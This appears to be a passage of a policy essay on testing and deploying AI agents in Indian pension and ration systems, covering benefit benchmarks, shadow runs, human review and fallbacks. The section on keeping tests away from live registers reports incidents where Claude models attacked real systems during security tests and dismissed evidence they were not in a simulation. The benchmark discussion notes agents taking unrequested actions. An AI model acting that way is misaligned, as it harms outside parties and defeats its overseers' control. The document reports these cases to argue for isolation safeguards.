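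Savitri can't delegate her yearly face check, because a token she signed six months ago doesn't show that she is alive now. An agent with permission to renew her pension every year might keep renewing it after her death, so somebody still has to see her.

Sharing a phone creates a different problem. Savitri's grandson has the number on file, so he could approve an agent in her name from another state. The signature would look the same whether he was doing what she asked or directing her pension into his own account. Woodruff and colleagues recommend separate, protected profiles for people who share a device, and a real chance to refuse. Separate profiles would help, but perhaps not much in a household where one person sets up the phone and knows everyone's PIN.

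Paid helpers raise the same doubt on a larger scale. He and colleagues expect a black market in China's agent registrations, as has happened with other real-name systems. Someone could pay or coerce a real person to pass the face check, then register any number of agents under that person's identity. A trace would lead to the person who passed the check, who might have no idea what the agents did. Similarly, a middleman in rural India could collect thumbprints from 300 pensioners and have one agent act for all of them. This extrapolates from a different kind of system, but ration dealers and district staff have already misused other people's identities.

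But an honest service-centre operator would leave almost the same trail. He may also handle 300 pensioners on one phone because none of them can use the website, and a rule against shared devices would cut off the people who most need help. It would be better to record the helper openly. The token could identify Savitri, the operator and the agent, and record any fee, so that the operator no longer has to pretend to be her. If one helper suddenly changed the bank accounts of 40 pensioners, the office could hold the changes, keep paying into the old accounts and send someone to ask the pensioners about the changes.

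Asking for consent at every step would not solve this. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start to approve them without thinking, and a pensioner who cannot read the screen will press whatever her helper points to. One short explanation, read to her in her own language, would probably help more than ten prompts. It should cover what the agent may do, who is helping and when the permission ends. The office should ask her again only for something serious, such as a new bank account, and preferably when the helper isn't in the room. She should also be able to cancel the permission by telling a village official, since the helper may have the phone.

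## Testing the agent before it handles live cases

A department has to test an agent before anyone's pension depends on the result, because a token can stop the agent from opening the wrong record but can't show how often it misreads the right one. A sensible order is to write the scheme's rules as cases with agreed answers, try the agent on old files, run it beside officials on real cases without letting its outputs change anything (a shadow run), and then release it one action and one district at a time.

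### Writing the rules as cases

A test case gives the facts in a file and what the agent must and must not do with them. For Savitri's invented pension scheme, a few might look like this:

| Facts in the file | The agent must | The agent must not |
|---|---|---|
| Her face check failed and her names differ by one letter, but everything else matches | Offer another way to show that she is alive, and draft a correction to the pension register | Change her Aadhaar record |
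| The death register lists a woman with a similar name and a different father | Treat them as two people | Recommend suspension |
| A death entry has a certificate number and Savitri's own Aadhaar number | Ask an officer to contact the family | Stop the pension |
| Nobody has replied and the deadline is tomorrow | Alert an officer while payments continue | Leave the case pending |
| She missed the deadline because she was in hospital | Pass her explanation to the officer | Decide whether the excuse is good enough |

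Each test case also needs a date. Delhi raised its income limit for ration cards to 250,000 rupees in July 2026, so a family earning 200,000 should fail the income test in June and pass it in August. An agent that picked up the old limit from a web page would wrongly fail the family in August. The test set should include incomes just below, at and just above the limit, because both clerks and programs tend to make mistakes there.

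The department can mark many of these cases automatically by comparing the register afterwards with what it should contain. τ²-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, works this way. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that in each task the agent must either refuse a request that breaks the policy or carry out a permitted one correctly, and that both the final database and the agent's statements to the customer must be right. Needless refusals should count as errors too. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), a set of tests from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, marks a model down both for helping someone fake an Aadhaar check and for declining to explain how enrolment works.

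The test file should leave out some facts the agent needs. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, gives agents an incomplete set of tax facts and a simulated taxpayer who answers only the specific question asked, so an agent that doesn't ask has to guess. In Savitri's case, the missing fact could be that her grandson has the phone.

Rules that are pure arithmetic don't need a language model once someone has turned them into ordinary code. The Beeck Center's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) describes four experiments at Georgetown University on whether models could help write that code, using seven US states' rules for food assistance and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The models (ChatGPT, Gemini and GPT-4o, all since superseded) wrote better code when the logic was simple and the instructions were detailed. As chatbots, they gave answers of mixed quality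 in a confident tone. The Beeck Center concluded that people must review the output. Reviewing one program is much easier than reviewing ten million separate answers, and an agent can then use the checked program to calculate each pension.

### Scores on benefit rules

The most detailed recent test of AI models on benefit rules is Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which contains 459 scenarios about SNAP, the US food assistance programme. SNAP specialists validated the marking criteria. One AI model plays the claimant and another marks the answers. The published scores are based on 230 of the scenarios. On 12 October 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 76.93%.

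That figure is the percentage of criteria met, and a typical question has six or seven. A question about money left on a benefit card, for example, has separate criteria for when the money expires and whether the claimant will get notice. If a model met each of six criteria 77% of the time, independently, it would meet all six on only about a fifth of questions. The real share is probably higher, because a model that understands a question will tend to meet most of its criteria. But an incomplete answer isn't always wrong, so Vals AI read too much into its scores in June when it concluded that people "still get incorrect answers nearly 30% of the time".

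The marking is also approximate, since the marking model's judgments matched the specialists' on 80.6% of the criteria in a sample. Where they differed, the model's judgments were about twice as likely to be too strict as too lenient, so human markers might have given somewhat higher scores.

Models did much better when they could ask questions. Their average score was 28.2% when they had to answer at once without searching the web, 32.7% with web search, 52.7% with follow-up questions and 58.4% with both. In the benchmark's first version, published in June, conversation and search helped about equally, so the advantage of conversation over search depends a good deal on how the test is built. Still, it would be unwise to give a pension agent a claimant's file but no way to contact the claimant.

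The specialists found that models struggled with local office procedures, recent changes in the law and questions that combine several rules. Denials had the lowest average score of any topic, 41.2%, but the test set had only three questions on them, and 14 from the stage at which people contest a denial or termination. With so few questions, an official can learn almost nothing about whether an agent can safely recommend ending a benefit, and none of the questions gives the agent any power over a claimant's record.

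Some newer models scored lower than the ones they followed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70.6%, about six points below the older Opus 5, and GPT-6 Sol scored 56.6%, compared with 66.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of this difference may be chance, but a department should run its own cases again before accepting a free upgrade from its supplier.

Over a longer period, models have improved. In *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, Guarino put one question about SNAP's asset limits to about 45 models from different dates and found that newer models did markedly better. The question is harder than it sounds because the rules vary by state. Willison (2025), in *Exploring Promptfoo via Dave Guarino’s SNAP evals*, quotes Guarino as saying that every applicant in Texas faces an asset limit and most in California do not. Models had similar trouble with tax rules, and in July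 2025 the best models got fewer than a third of simplified US tax returns right, according to *TaxCalcBench* (2025).

Guarino works at Propel, which makes an app for SNAP recipients. Propel also tests whether an answer is useful and whether acting on it could harm the person. The answer "You may be eligible, please contact your local office" is never wrong, but it doesn't help someone who has just spent an hour on hold with that office.

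### Following a policy while using tools

An agent must follow rules as well as know them. In tau-bench, the family of tests that includes τ²-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up information, and changes a database while following a written policy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes such tasks as well suited to measuring reliability because violations of explicit rules can be counted. Leading models now pass more than 80% of the older tasks, such as changing a flight.

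*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder version in which the agent works for an invented bank and must find the policy itself among about 700 documents. This is closer to the work of a pension office, where the answer may be in a circular from three years ago. Sierra, the company behind the test, reports in *𝜏-knowledge* that a task takes 9.5 tool calls on average and sometimes as many as 33.

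| Date | Best model | Passed on the first try | Passed four times out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Later in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| Separate run, undated | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | Not reported |

The 51.3% is from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which ran the same test independently, so it is only roughly comparable with the other rows. Progress has been fast, but the best agent still failed about half the tasks. Better access to manuals would solve only part of the problem. When the March models were given the right documents directly, the best score was only about 40%.

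The last column shows that GPT-5.5 passed all four tries on 20.6% of tasks. It passed 37.4% of first tries, so if its failures were random, it would have passed all four only 2% of the time (0.374⁴). It must handle some tasks almost every time and others almost never. A department should therefore run each test case several times. A case that passes only sometimes shows that the agent is unreliable there, while one that always fails points to a kind of claimant it can't yet serve.

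Sierra also found that many models completed the right actions and then took others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer had only asked for a new card. A pension agent might similarly renew Savitri's pension correctly and then, without being asked, change how her name is recorded in another register.

These tests have faults of their own. *J-tau* (2026) reports that even after revisions, tau-bench contains tasks that are impossible or have more than one right answer, and that its way of combining scores makes some models look better than they are. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for real ones. This is probably true of pensioners too, since a real claimant asked for her date of birth may say only that she was born the year after the flood, where a simulated one would give the date.

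### Twelve steps at 99%

Suppose Savitri's renewal takes the agent twelve steps, from opening her entry to requesting a visit, and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. It would then complete 0.99¹², or about 89%, of such renewals without an error. In ten million renewals, more than 1.1 million would contain at least one error. If the agent got each step right 99.9% of the time, 98.8% of renewals would be error-free.

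The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that every step is equally risky, and that nothing later in the process catches a mistake. Agents can recheck their work, and many errors are harmless, so 1.1 million errors would not mean 1.1 million stopped pensions. The assumption of independence is the most doubtful. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes for 98% of claimants, but fails half the time at each step for the other 2%, whose records are messy. The average per step is still 99%. Now 98% of cases are free of errors, which looks far better, but the remaining 200,000 of ten million claimants have an error in almost every renewal. The banking results suggest that real errors are at least partly concentrated in this way.

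### Speech and Indian languages

Many claimants would deal with an agent by phone, and agents complete fewer tasks by voice than in writing. In *τ-Voice*, which reuses tau-bench tasks in spoken form, GPT-5 completed 85% of tasks in writing, while voice agents completed between 31% and 51% in clear audio. Sierra reports that the best voice score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, so any figure for voice agents will soon be out of date.

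There are fewer results for Indian languages, and most are older. *VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) tested spoken requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu and Malayalam. The best system filled in the details of a request correctly 60.6% of the time in English and 39.2% in the Indian languages. When one action depended on the result of another, the best scores were 14.8% in English and 4.3% in the Indian languages. The models were small or are now out of date, so these scores don't represent the best current systems. The paper also traced many errors to transcription. In the Indian languages other than Hindi, replacing the speech software's transcript with a correct one improved the accuracy of the details by at least 24%, and a speech model made for Indian languages recovered around half of the accuracy lost to bad transcription. The test used synthetic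 voices without background noise, so it was easier than handling real calls from noisy places.

*IndicFDB* (2026) tests whether voice agents speak at the right time, which transcripts don't capture. It covers ten languages spoken in India, including Indian English. None of the seven systems tested could both answer quickly and wait through a pause. An agent that doesn't wait may move on while an elderly caller is still looking for his pension number.

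*Inspect India Evals* is the Indian government's own effort, and its first results mainly show that it used too few questions. The ministry tested five models with five questions in each category. On questions about Aadhaar and similar public systems, two models got all five right and one got a single question right. That was the only statistically significant difference between models. Even five right answers out of five are compatible with a true error rate of up to 45%. On general knowledge, one model scored 0% in English and 60% in Gujarati, a gap that almost certainly reflects the small number of questions more than the model's ability. The ministry recommends at least 50 questions for each task.

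A department could base its test on *SEATauBench* (2026), which translates the conversation, the software tools and the policy separately so that testers can trace a drop in the score to one of them. In Jharkhand, the conversation might be in Hindi or Santali while the register is in Roman letters, so an agent could understand Savitri and still spell her name in a way that doesn't match the register.

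### Old files with wrong answers

Once the agent passes the written cases, the department can try it on past files, which contain odd combinations of circumstances that nobody would think to invent. The department can compare the agent's decisions with those that officials made at the time, but this works badly if the officials were wrong.

Haryana, for instance, later restored 65% of the pensions that it stopped in 2022 and early 2023. Tested against the original decisions on these cases, an agent that copied them all would score 100%, while one that correctly recognised the people whose pensions were later restored would score 35%. A supplier looking only at the score would probably change the second agent to match the old decisions. A model trained on these records would also learn the original mistakes, and would make them faster.

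Later corrections are better labels, but they are incomplete. Officials often correct an error only after someone complains, so the files of people who gave up still record a wrongful cancellation as proper. People an office discouraged from applying may have no file.

A more reliable approach is to draw a random sample of old files and have two experienced officers decide each one again, separately and without seeing the original decision. If they disagree, or if the papers don't show whether the person was alive on the date in question, someone should visit. Some files will remain unclear, and the department should count them separately instead of guessing.

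The agent should see each file as it was on the day of the decision. Today's register may already show that a pension was restored, which would reveal the correct answer. The department should also withhold some files from the supplier, whose engineers might otherwise adjust the agent until it passes on those files.

### Keeping tests away from live registers

An agent will make mistakes during testing, so the test version must have no way to reach a real person's record. It is not enough for everyone involved to believe that it cannot reach one.

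*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' real systems during security tests. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. According to their instructions, they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

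In one test, the invented company's name matched a real company's web address. When Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional target, it found and attacked the real one, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model identified the system as real in all four runs but continued. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It kept reasoning that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence to the contrary.

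Anthropic at first treated the four incidents mainly as operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models had also shown biased reasoning, dismissing evidence that would have required them to stop. When it recreated the scenario involving Mythos 5, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four.

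The comparison with a pension office is limited because these models were told to attack something and ran without their usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But a pension agent could do harm without breaking into anything. If a test tells it to suspend "Savitri Devi", a name many real people share, and the login happens to work on the live register, the agent could suspend a real person just by following instructions.

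Telling the agent that it is in a test gives no protection, and may make it less careful. The test system needs its own network, logins that the live register rejects, and invented identity numbers in a format that no real person could have. Its messages should go to a dummy inbox, or a real person may get a text saying that their pension has ended. Before each round, an engineer should try to reach the live register from inside the test system and confirm that the attempt fails. Anthropic's similar list of measures that might have helped includes checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the test. The organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

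Giving an agent access deliberately during testing needs as much care as preventing accidental access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute intentionally gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

### The shadow run

Testing on old files can't show how the agent handles this month's cases, so the next stage is to run it on current cases while officials decide them as usual. The department gives the agent a copy of the relevant records, refreshed each night, and stores its proposed actions where nobody can carry them out. Officials shouldn't see these proposals before making their own decisions, because they may start to agree with the agent.

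Suppose the agent and the officials handle the same 3,000 renewals and disagree on 120. An independent team investigates all 120 and might find the agent wrong in 70, the officials wrong in 40 and the rest unclear. The team should also check a random sample of the 2,880 cases on which the agent and the officials agreed, because comparing their decisions would not reveal errors they both made. If both were wrong in 3 of 300 sampled cases, there are probably about 29 such errors among the 2,880.

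The test run should last through at least one renewal deadline. If the agent would have left an entitled person's case open past that deadline, the case counts as a wrongful suspension.

A shadow run can't test anything that depends on a person's reply. The agent may propose a phone call to Savitri, but nobody makes it, so the department doesn't learn whether she would have understood. The department can test some of this by paying pensioners to call the agent in the test system, using their own phones and invented files. They will be better at finding the agent's faults than a simulated user.

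### What 3,000 clean trials can show

If the independent team finds no wrongful suspensions in 3,000 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, the team would have about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of finding none. Over ten million renewals, the agent would wrongly suspend about 10,000 people.

If an agent completes 3,000 trials without a wrongful suspension, the 95% upper limit on wrongful suspensions in a system of 10 million people is still about 10,000. The true number may be zero. The upper limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of error-free trials, so lowering the limit to 1,000 people would take 30,000 trials without an error. A single wrongful suspension in 3,000 trials would raise it to nearly 16,000 people.

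The arithmetic holds only if the 3,000 are a random sample of the entitled people the agent will later handle, their cases are independent, and the investigators notice every wrongful suspension. Cases from one well-run district don't meet the first condition. The result also doesn't carry over to a model the supplier has changed or to another state whose register has different gaps.

Even a proper random sample may measure the error rate poorly for the people most at risk. If 5% of claimants have names that differ between registers, the sample of 3,000 will include about 150 of them. Finding no errors in those 150 cases is still consistent with a true error rate of 2%. Ten million renewals would include 500,000 such people, and a 2% error rate would wrongly suspend 10,000 of them. All the wrongful suspensions that the test could have missed might therefore fall on this one group, while the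 department reports an overall error rate below one in a thousand.

The remedy is to test many more people from the groups for whom the agent is likely to fail:

- **Manual workers**, whose fingerprints often fail.
- **Old people**, who may have outdated photographs, no birth certificate, and a phone number that belongs to a grandson.
- **Disabled people**, who may be unable to blink for a camera, hear a voice agent or travel to an office.
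- **People with name variants**, including women whose names changed at marriage and people whose names clerks spell in several ways in Roman letters.

With 3,000 entitled people from each group, the department could apply the 0.1% ceiling to every group separately. It should publish the results alongside a reweighted overall rate. Some people belong to several groups. For example, a deaf 80-year-old widow with two spellings of her name may face difficulties that would not show up in any single group's average.

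The department can also test the agent on pairs of invented files that are identical except for one detail. If the agent renews a claim when both registers have "Savitri" but proposes suspension when one has "Sabitri", the department has found a fault without the cost of thousands of trials. Pairs can't show how common the fault will be among real claimants, so they only supplement the random sample.

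### Releasing one action and one district at a time

An agent's success at one action is weak evidence that it will succeed at another. An agent that drafts corrections well may be poor at judging whether two records describe the same person. The department should therefore decide separately whether to allow each action in its inventory, beginning with those that are easy to reverse. It might let the agent explain renewals in April, draft them in June and recommend approvals in the autumn, if the results justify each step. It does not have to let the agent stop payments at any stage.

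Propel has tried using consumer browser agents to complete SNAP applications, and thinks specialised ones could help millions of families after further development. It is reasonable for an early release to fill in a form that the claimant then reads, but not to submit it without her, even though submitting takes the software only one more click.

The first districts should include at least one with poor phone coverage and many manual workers. Starting with the state capital would make the agent look good and leave the hard cases until it was running everywhere. The remaining districts can follow in a random order, as in the Jharkhand experiment.

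Officials should write down the conditions for expansion before they see any results. For example, the agent may move to the next five districts if no group's rate of missed payments has risen by more than a stated amount and claimants are making no more trips than before. A minister who has already announced a national launch date will find it hard to accept such a condition. The department should also keep checking the agent after release, because registers and claimants change. If the supplier replaces the model, the department should retest the agent on the written cases and in a shorter shadow run before the agent handles another renewal.

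## Setting up human review, fallback and appeal

Even an agent that has passed every test will propose some wrong suspensions, so the usual safeguard is to have an official approve each suspension. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that American policymakers are making this "human in the loop" their default safeguard, both in the White House's national framework and in state legislation. Human approval works only if the official has a real chance of noticing a mistake. Claimants also need another way to collect the benefit when a check fails, and a way to contest an official's wrong decision.

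### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that these policies rest on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and he concludes from the research that they mostly can't. He also thinks the requirement itself does harm, because having someone sign off on a faulty system's results makes the system look safe and lets the agency and its supplier blame that person for its errors.

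Three experiments in the Netherlands had more mixed results. Participants received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. In the first experiment, with 605 people, they were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. The second, with 904 people, repeated that result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this bias. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more careful.

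These experiments compared two sources of advice, so they don't show how often people accept bad advice from either. The second result is more worrying for a benefit office, because a reviewer who already suspects a certain community of cheating may accept the agent's mistakes about that community and question its mistakes about everyone else. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a related experiment in 2025, in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with an AI system's recommendations. They were about as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair.

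The best evidence against Green's argument comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a call. A technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. Human involvement also appears to have helped at Michigan's unemployment agency. The agency later reversed 44% of the fraud findings in which an employee had played some part, which is still a high rate but far lower than the rate for fully automated findings.

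The hotline staff had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, which gave them information the score did not capture. This is probably why they did better than Green would expect. A pension officer who sees only an agent's summary has no other information to check it against.

Green argues that an agency should show that its form of oversight works, and obtain public approval, before it adopts an algorithm. A pension department can get some of that evidence cheaply by mixing 200 invented cases, each containing a wrongful suspension, into the reviewers' practice queue and counting how many they stop. If they stop 120, they catch 60% of such errors. At that rate, if an agent proposed 10,000 wrongful suspensions, officers would approve 4,000 of them.

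### What a reviewer needs

The reviewer should see the original records before the agent's recommendation. In Savitri's case, that means the pension entry and the death entry side by side, with blank fields visible, and a list of everyone the agent tried to contact. A single score is a poor substitute for these details. When a migrant completes e-KYC in another state, the home state has to compare the new data with the ration card record, and an advisory from the Department of Food and Public Distribution allows the screen to display a matching percentage. An official who sees "81%" beside two names will be tempted to treat it as a pass mark. She would check more carefully if the screen showed that the names were similar and that one record had no date of birth.

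The reviewer must also be able to disagree with the agent without being penalised. Officials in Telangana had to give reasons to overrule the state's matching software but not to agree with it, so agreeing was less work. A department can reverse this by requiring a written reason for every suspension and none for continuing to pay. It should not rank reviewers by how many cases they close or how much money they save. A manager could still ask why one officer rejects half of the agent's proposals when her colleagues reject a tenth, as long as he also asks the colleagues why they reject so few.

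Whether the payment stops before or after human review matters as much. If it stops before, the claimant is left without money and may miss meals while the reviewer is busy, ill or on leave. Continuing to pay until the reviewer decides means the same delay costs the state one more payment instead.

### Staffing 100,000 reviews

Departments are more likely to skimp on time than on any other condition. Green, who works at the Ford School, has pointed out that human overseers tend to have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, 2025). Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 suspensions a month across a large state, and a reviewer has 130 working hours a month for cases after leave, meetings and training.

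| Time per case | Hours a month | Reviewers | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 3,333 | 26 | Read the agent's summary and approve it |
| 20 minutes | 33,333 | 256 | Open both records, compare them, read the contact log and make one phone call |
| 20 minutes, plus a three-hour visit in one case out of ten | 63,333 | 487 | The same, and see the person when the papers don't settle it |

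With 26 reviewers, each would decide 3,900 cases a month and have time to check almost nothing, yet the department could still truthfully tell a court that a human approved every suspension. With 256, each would decide 390 a month, or about 20 a day, which is steady work but possible. The visits nearly double the total, although village officials could make many of them.

The number of reviewers should limit the number of suspensions. A department that can afford only 100 reviewers can properly examine 39,000 cases. It would be better to let the other 61,000 wait, with their payments continuing, and have the agent propose fewer suspensions next month. The department will be tempted instead to clear the queue by cutting the time per case to just under eight minutes.

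The agent can also shorten the queue. If it looked for independent evidence that a person was alive, such as a recent clinic visit, before proposing to list them as dead, it might drop 80,000 of the 100,000 proposals itself. Reviewing the remaining 20,000 at 20 minutes each would take about 51 reviewers. Dropping a proposal leaves the person's pension running, so the department can check only a sample of the dropped proposals, whereas it could not rely on a sample for suspensions.

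### Two ways to introduce a fingerprint check

Human review catches errors in the office, but there is often no official to ask at the counter, and someone whose fingerprint check fails needs to be paid or fed the same day. India has used fingerprint checks both with and without a workable manual alternative.

Andhra Pradesh, in the south-east, gave biometric smartcards to pensioners and to workers on the national rural jobs scheme. For *Building State Capacity* (2016), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar arranged for the state to introduce the cards in a random order across 157 sub-districts with 19 million people, much as they later did with ration machines in Jharkhand. A local woman, hired through a bank's contractor, brought the cash to the village. Her device selected one of the recipient's ten fingers at random and compared its print with the one stored on the card.

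The state switched a village to the new system once 40% of the beneficiaries there had cards. Beneficiaries without cards still got their money. The woman who made the payments gave them cash, ticked them off on a paper list and took a thumbprint in ink. Two years on, only about half of all payments used a smartcard.

Even so, the share of jobs-scheme money that went missing fell by 12.7 percentage points, or 41%, and the share of pension money by 2.8 points, or 47%. Government spending did not change, so the recovered money went to the workers and pensioners. Workers spent 22 minutes less collecting each payment and received it at least five days sooner. The researchers looked for groups that had lost access and found none. The share of households that got work under the scheme rose by seven points, apparently because officials who could no longer claim wages in a villager's name found it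 easier to give the villager the job.

Theft fell among people with cards, but there was no sign of a fall among those paid manually from the paper list. Invented beneficiaries probably remained on that list too. Muralidharan and colleagues at first regarded the manual payments as a loophole, but later suspected that these payments were the reason nobody was shut out.

The same researchers compare the two states in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022).

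| | Andhra Pradesh | Jharkhand |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Wages and pensions | Grain |
| Pace | Gradual, over three to five years | Machines in over 90% of shops within six months |
| People not yet linked or enrolled | Paid from a paper list | About 23% had no linked number when the check became compulsory |
| When the fingerprint failed | Staff could override the check | A code sent to a phone, which many people did not have |
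| Who gained from reduced theft | Beneficiaries | The government |

Jharkhand's reform shut out some entitled people, while Andhra Pradesh's apparently did not. The states differed in too many ways to credit the overrides for the whole difference. Andhra Pradesh also brought the payment point closer to people's homes, and a woman handing over cash has less to hide than a dealer whose stock is short. Muralidharan and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to priorities, since Andhra Pradesh's government wanted to improve the service and Jharkhand's wanted to save money. Still, generous overrides were part of how Andhra Pradesh put the service first. The comparison disproves the claim that a state must close every manual route before it can reduce theft.

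### A fallback at the ration shop

India's rules already provide a fallback for every scheme. UIDAI issued a circular on exceptions in October 2017, and the Cabinet Secretariat issued guidelines that December. UIDAI (2019) referred all state governments to both documents. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Aadhaar Related Technical Glitches* (2020) sets out the steps. Departments may provide iris scanners alongside fingerprint scanners. If there is no connection, they may use printed coupons with a QR code, or one-time codes. Where no online check is feasible, the person may receive the benefit by showing that they have an Aadhaar number, and the office records this in a register for periodic audit.

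The last step matters most, because the earlier ones can fail for the same reasons as the fingerprint check. *Aadhaar enabled Public Distribution System in Delhi* (Singh and Chhatre, 2018) reported that one-time codes failed 18% of the time in Delhi's ration shops in March 2018, compared with 0.5% for fingerprints and 2% for iris scans. On busy days the machines also kept losing their connection to the ration server, and a code sent to a phone is little help when the machine is offline.

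People without an Aadhaar number face a different obstacle. In a February 2017 notification, the food ministry asked them for their ration card, proof that they had applied for Aadhaar, and a further document (The Hans India, 2017). People who have all three are unlikely to be the ones the fallback was meant for.

Dealers may also get into trouble for using the fallback. Scroll.in reported the case of Abdul Aziz, who had run a ration shop in Rajasthan since 1970. In December 2015, the fingerprint machine rejected about 200 of his nearly 860 customers, even after they had tried all ten fingers on ten different days. He used the machine's manual override to give them their grain and wrote their names in a register. In January the machine broke and he used the override again. On 29 February the government demanded that he and 13 other dealers explain why they had used it. By then the state had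 ordered dealers to hand out grain only through the machine, and several of Aziz's customers had stopped coming.

The officials had some reason for concern, because a dealer who wanted to steal a quarter of his grain would produce a register much like Aziz's. The fallback therefore has to leave evidence that lets an inspector tell the two dealers apart, or the state will eventually shut it down.

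A workable procedure could require the dealer to hand over the grain after three failed attempts or half an hour without a connection. He writes down the card number, who came, why the check failed and how many kilos he gave, and the customer signs or leaves a thumbprint and takes a copy. The state counts those kilos as distributed, so the dealer's next delivery is not reduced. The dealer can authorise this himself once. If the same household needs it again the next month, somebody with no stake in the grain should confirm who they are. In Andhra Pradesh's Krishna district, the village revenue officer vouches for people when the digital system fails, an arrangement that the Center for Global Development calls a "human failsafe". The officer should be able to confirm after the household has received its grain, so that nobody goes hungry waiting for him.

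Random visits to households are the main check on dealers who invent exceptions. Suppose a shop records 15 exceptions in a month and the dealer invented five of them. An inspector who picks three of the 15 households at random and asks what they received has a 74% chance of reaching at least one of the five. Over two such months, the chance rises to 93%. If a shop's exceptions suddenly double, the inspector should visit more households. A fixed limit on exceptions would be simpler, but once the dealer had used it up, the next person who needed an exception would get nothing.

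Someone whose fingers are permanently worn should not have to fail the fingerprint check three times every month. Muralidharan and colleagues suggest that people who always use the same shop could do a full online check once a year and offline checks in between, which the dealer would upload monthly. If a labourer's prints no longer scan at all, the village official could record an exemption for the year.

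An agent could detect the third failure, open the exception, read the dealer the steps and ask the village official to visit. It should have no power to refuse an exception, and the paper form has to work when the agent is down. The agent must also record the exception as a collection. Otherwise the card would look "inactive" after a few months, and the family would lose its ration because it had used the exception procedure.

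### Writing the notice

If a reviewer thinks a benefit should end, the claimant has to hear about it first, in enough detail to answer. A notice that she "failed verification" gives her nothing to correct. For Savitri, a usable one could be this short:

> We propose to stop your old-age pension from 1 June, but we have not stopped it yet. A pension ends when the pensioner dies. Entry 4471 in the death register is for a Sabitri Devi in your district, but it gives no Aadhaar number or father's name, so we cannot tell whether it is about you. If it is not about you, tell any village official or call the number below before 20 May. You do not need to bring a document. R. Kumari, district pension officer, will decide. If you disagree with her decision, you can appeal, and we will keep paying you until the appeal is over.

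This wording identifies the record and the rule, and explains how Savitri can correct the mistake. It also states how weak the evidence is, which many offices would rather not put in writing. Doing so protects the office too, because an officer who has to sign a sentence like "we cannot tell whether it is about you" may decide to send someone to visit her instead.

If a welfare recipient's contact number is for her grandson's phone in another state, the agent can still send a text message, but the deadline should run from the day someone hands her the notice and reads it to her in a language she speaks. Failing to find her doesn't show that she is dead, since she may be staying with her daughter for the harvest.

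### Who must prove what

The office should bear the burden of proof, rather than Savitri, because it wants to make the change and holds the registers. It should show that entry 4471 is about her, that the entry is accurate, and that the rule applies. Muralidharan and colleagues likewise argue that the government should bear a high burden of proof before it deletes a ration card. Ideally, they write, it would combine a field visit with records showing that nobody had used a linked card for 12 consecutive months. The visit is essential because a card can also go unused when fingerprint checks fail.

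| The question | Who should prove it | What would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Is the pensioner dead? | The office | A death certificate number that leads to her, and an attempt to reach the family |
| Does the family own the car? | The office | The registration in a member's name, matched on more than the name |
| Is the household's income over the limit? | The office, then the claimant | A record that names the earner and the source; the family can answer it |
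| Did she have a good reason for missing a deadline? | The claimant | Her own account, unless something contradicts it |
| Does she qualify for a new benefit? | The claimant | The documents that the scheme lists, minus any that the state already holds |

An office can't pay everyone who applies, even if the last row looks harsh. Still, the office can avoid asking a widow for a certificate that another department issued to her.

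For the same reason, payments should continue during an appeal. *Goldberg* required a hearing before welfare stopped, and a three-month appeal without payment does little to help someone who lives on the money. If 1,000 people appeal over pensions of 1,000 rupees a month and each appeal takes three months, paying all of them costs 3 million rupees. Haryana later restored about 65% of the pensions it had stopped. At that rate, 650 of the 1,000 would be entitled to their pensions, and about 1 million rupees would go to people who were not. Stopping payments during appeals would save that 1 million rupees but leave the 650 entitled people without their pensions for three months.

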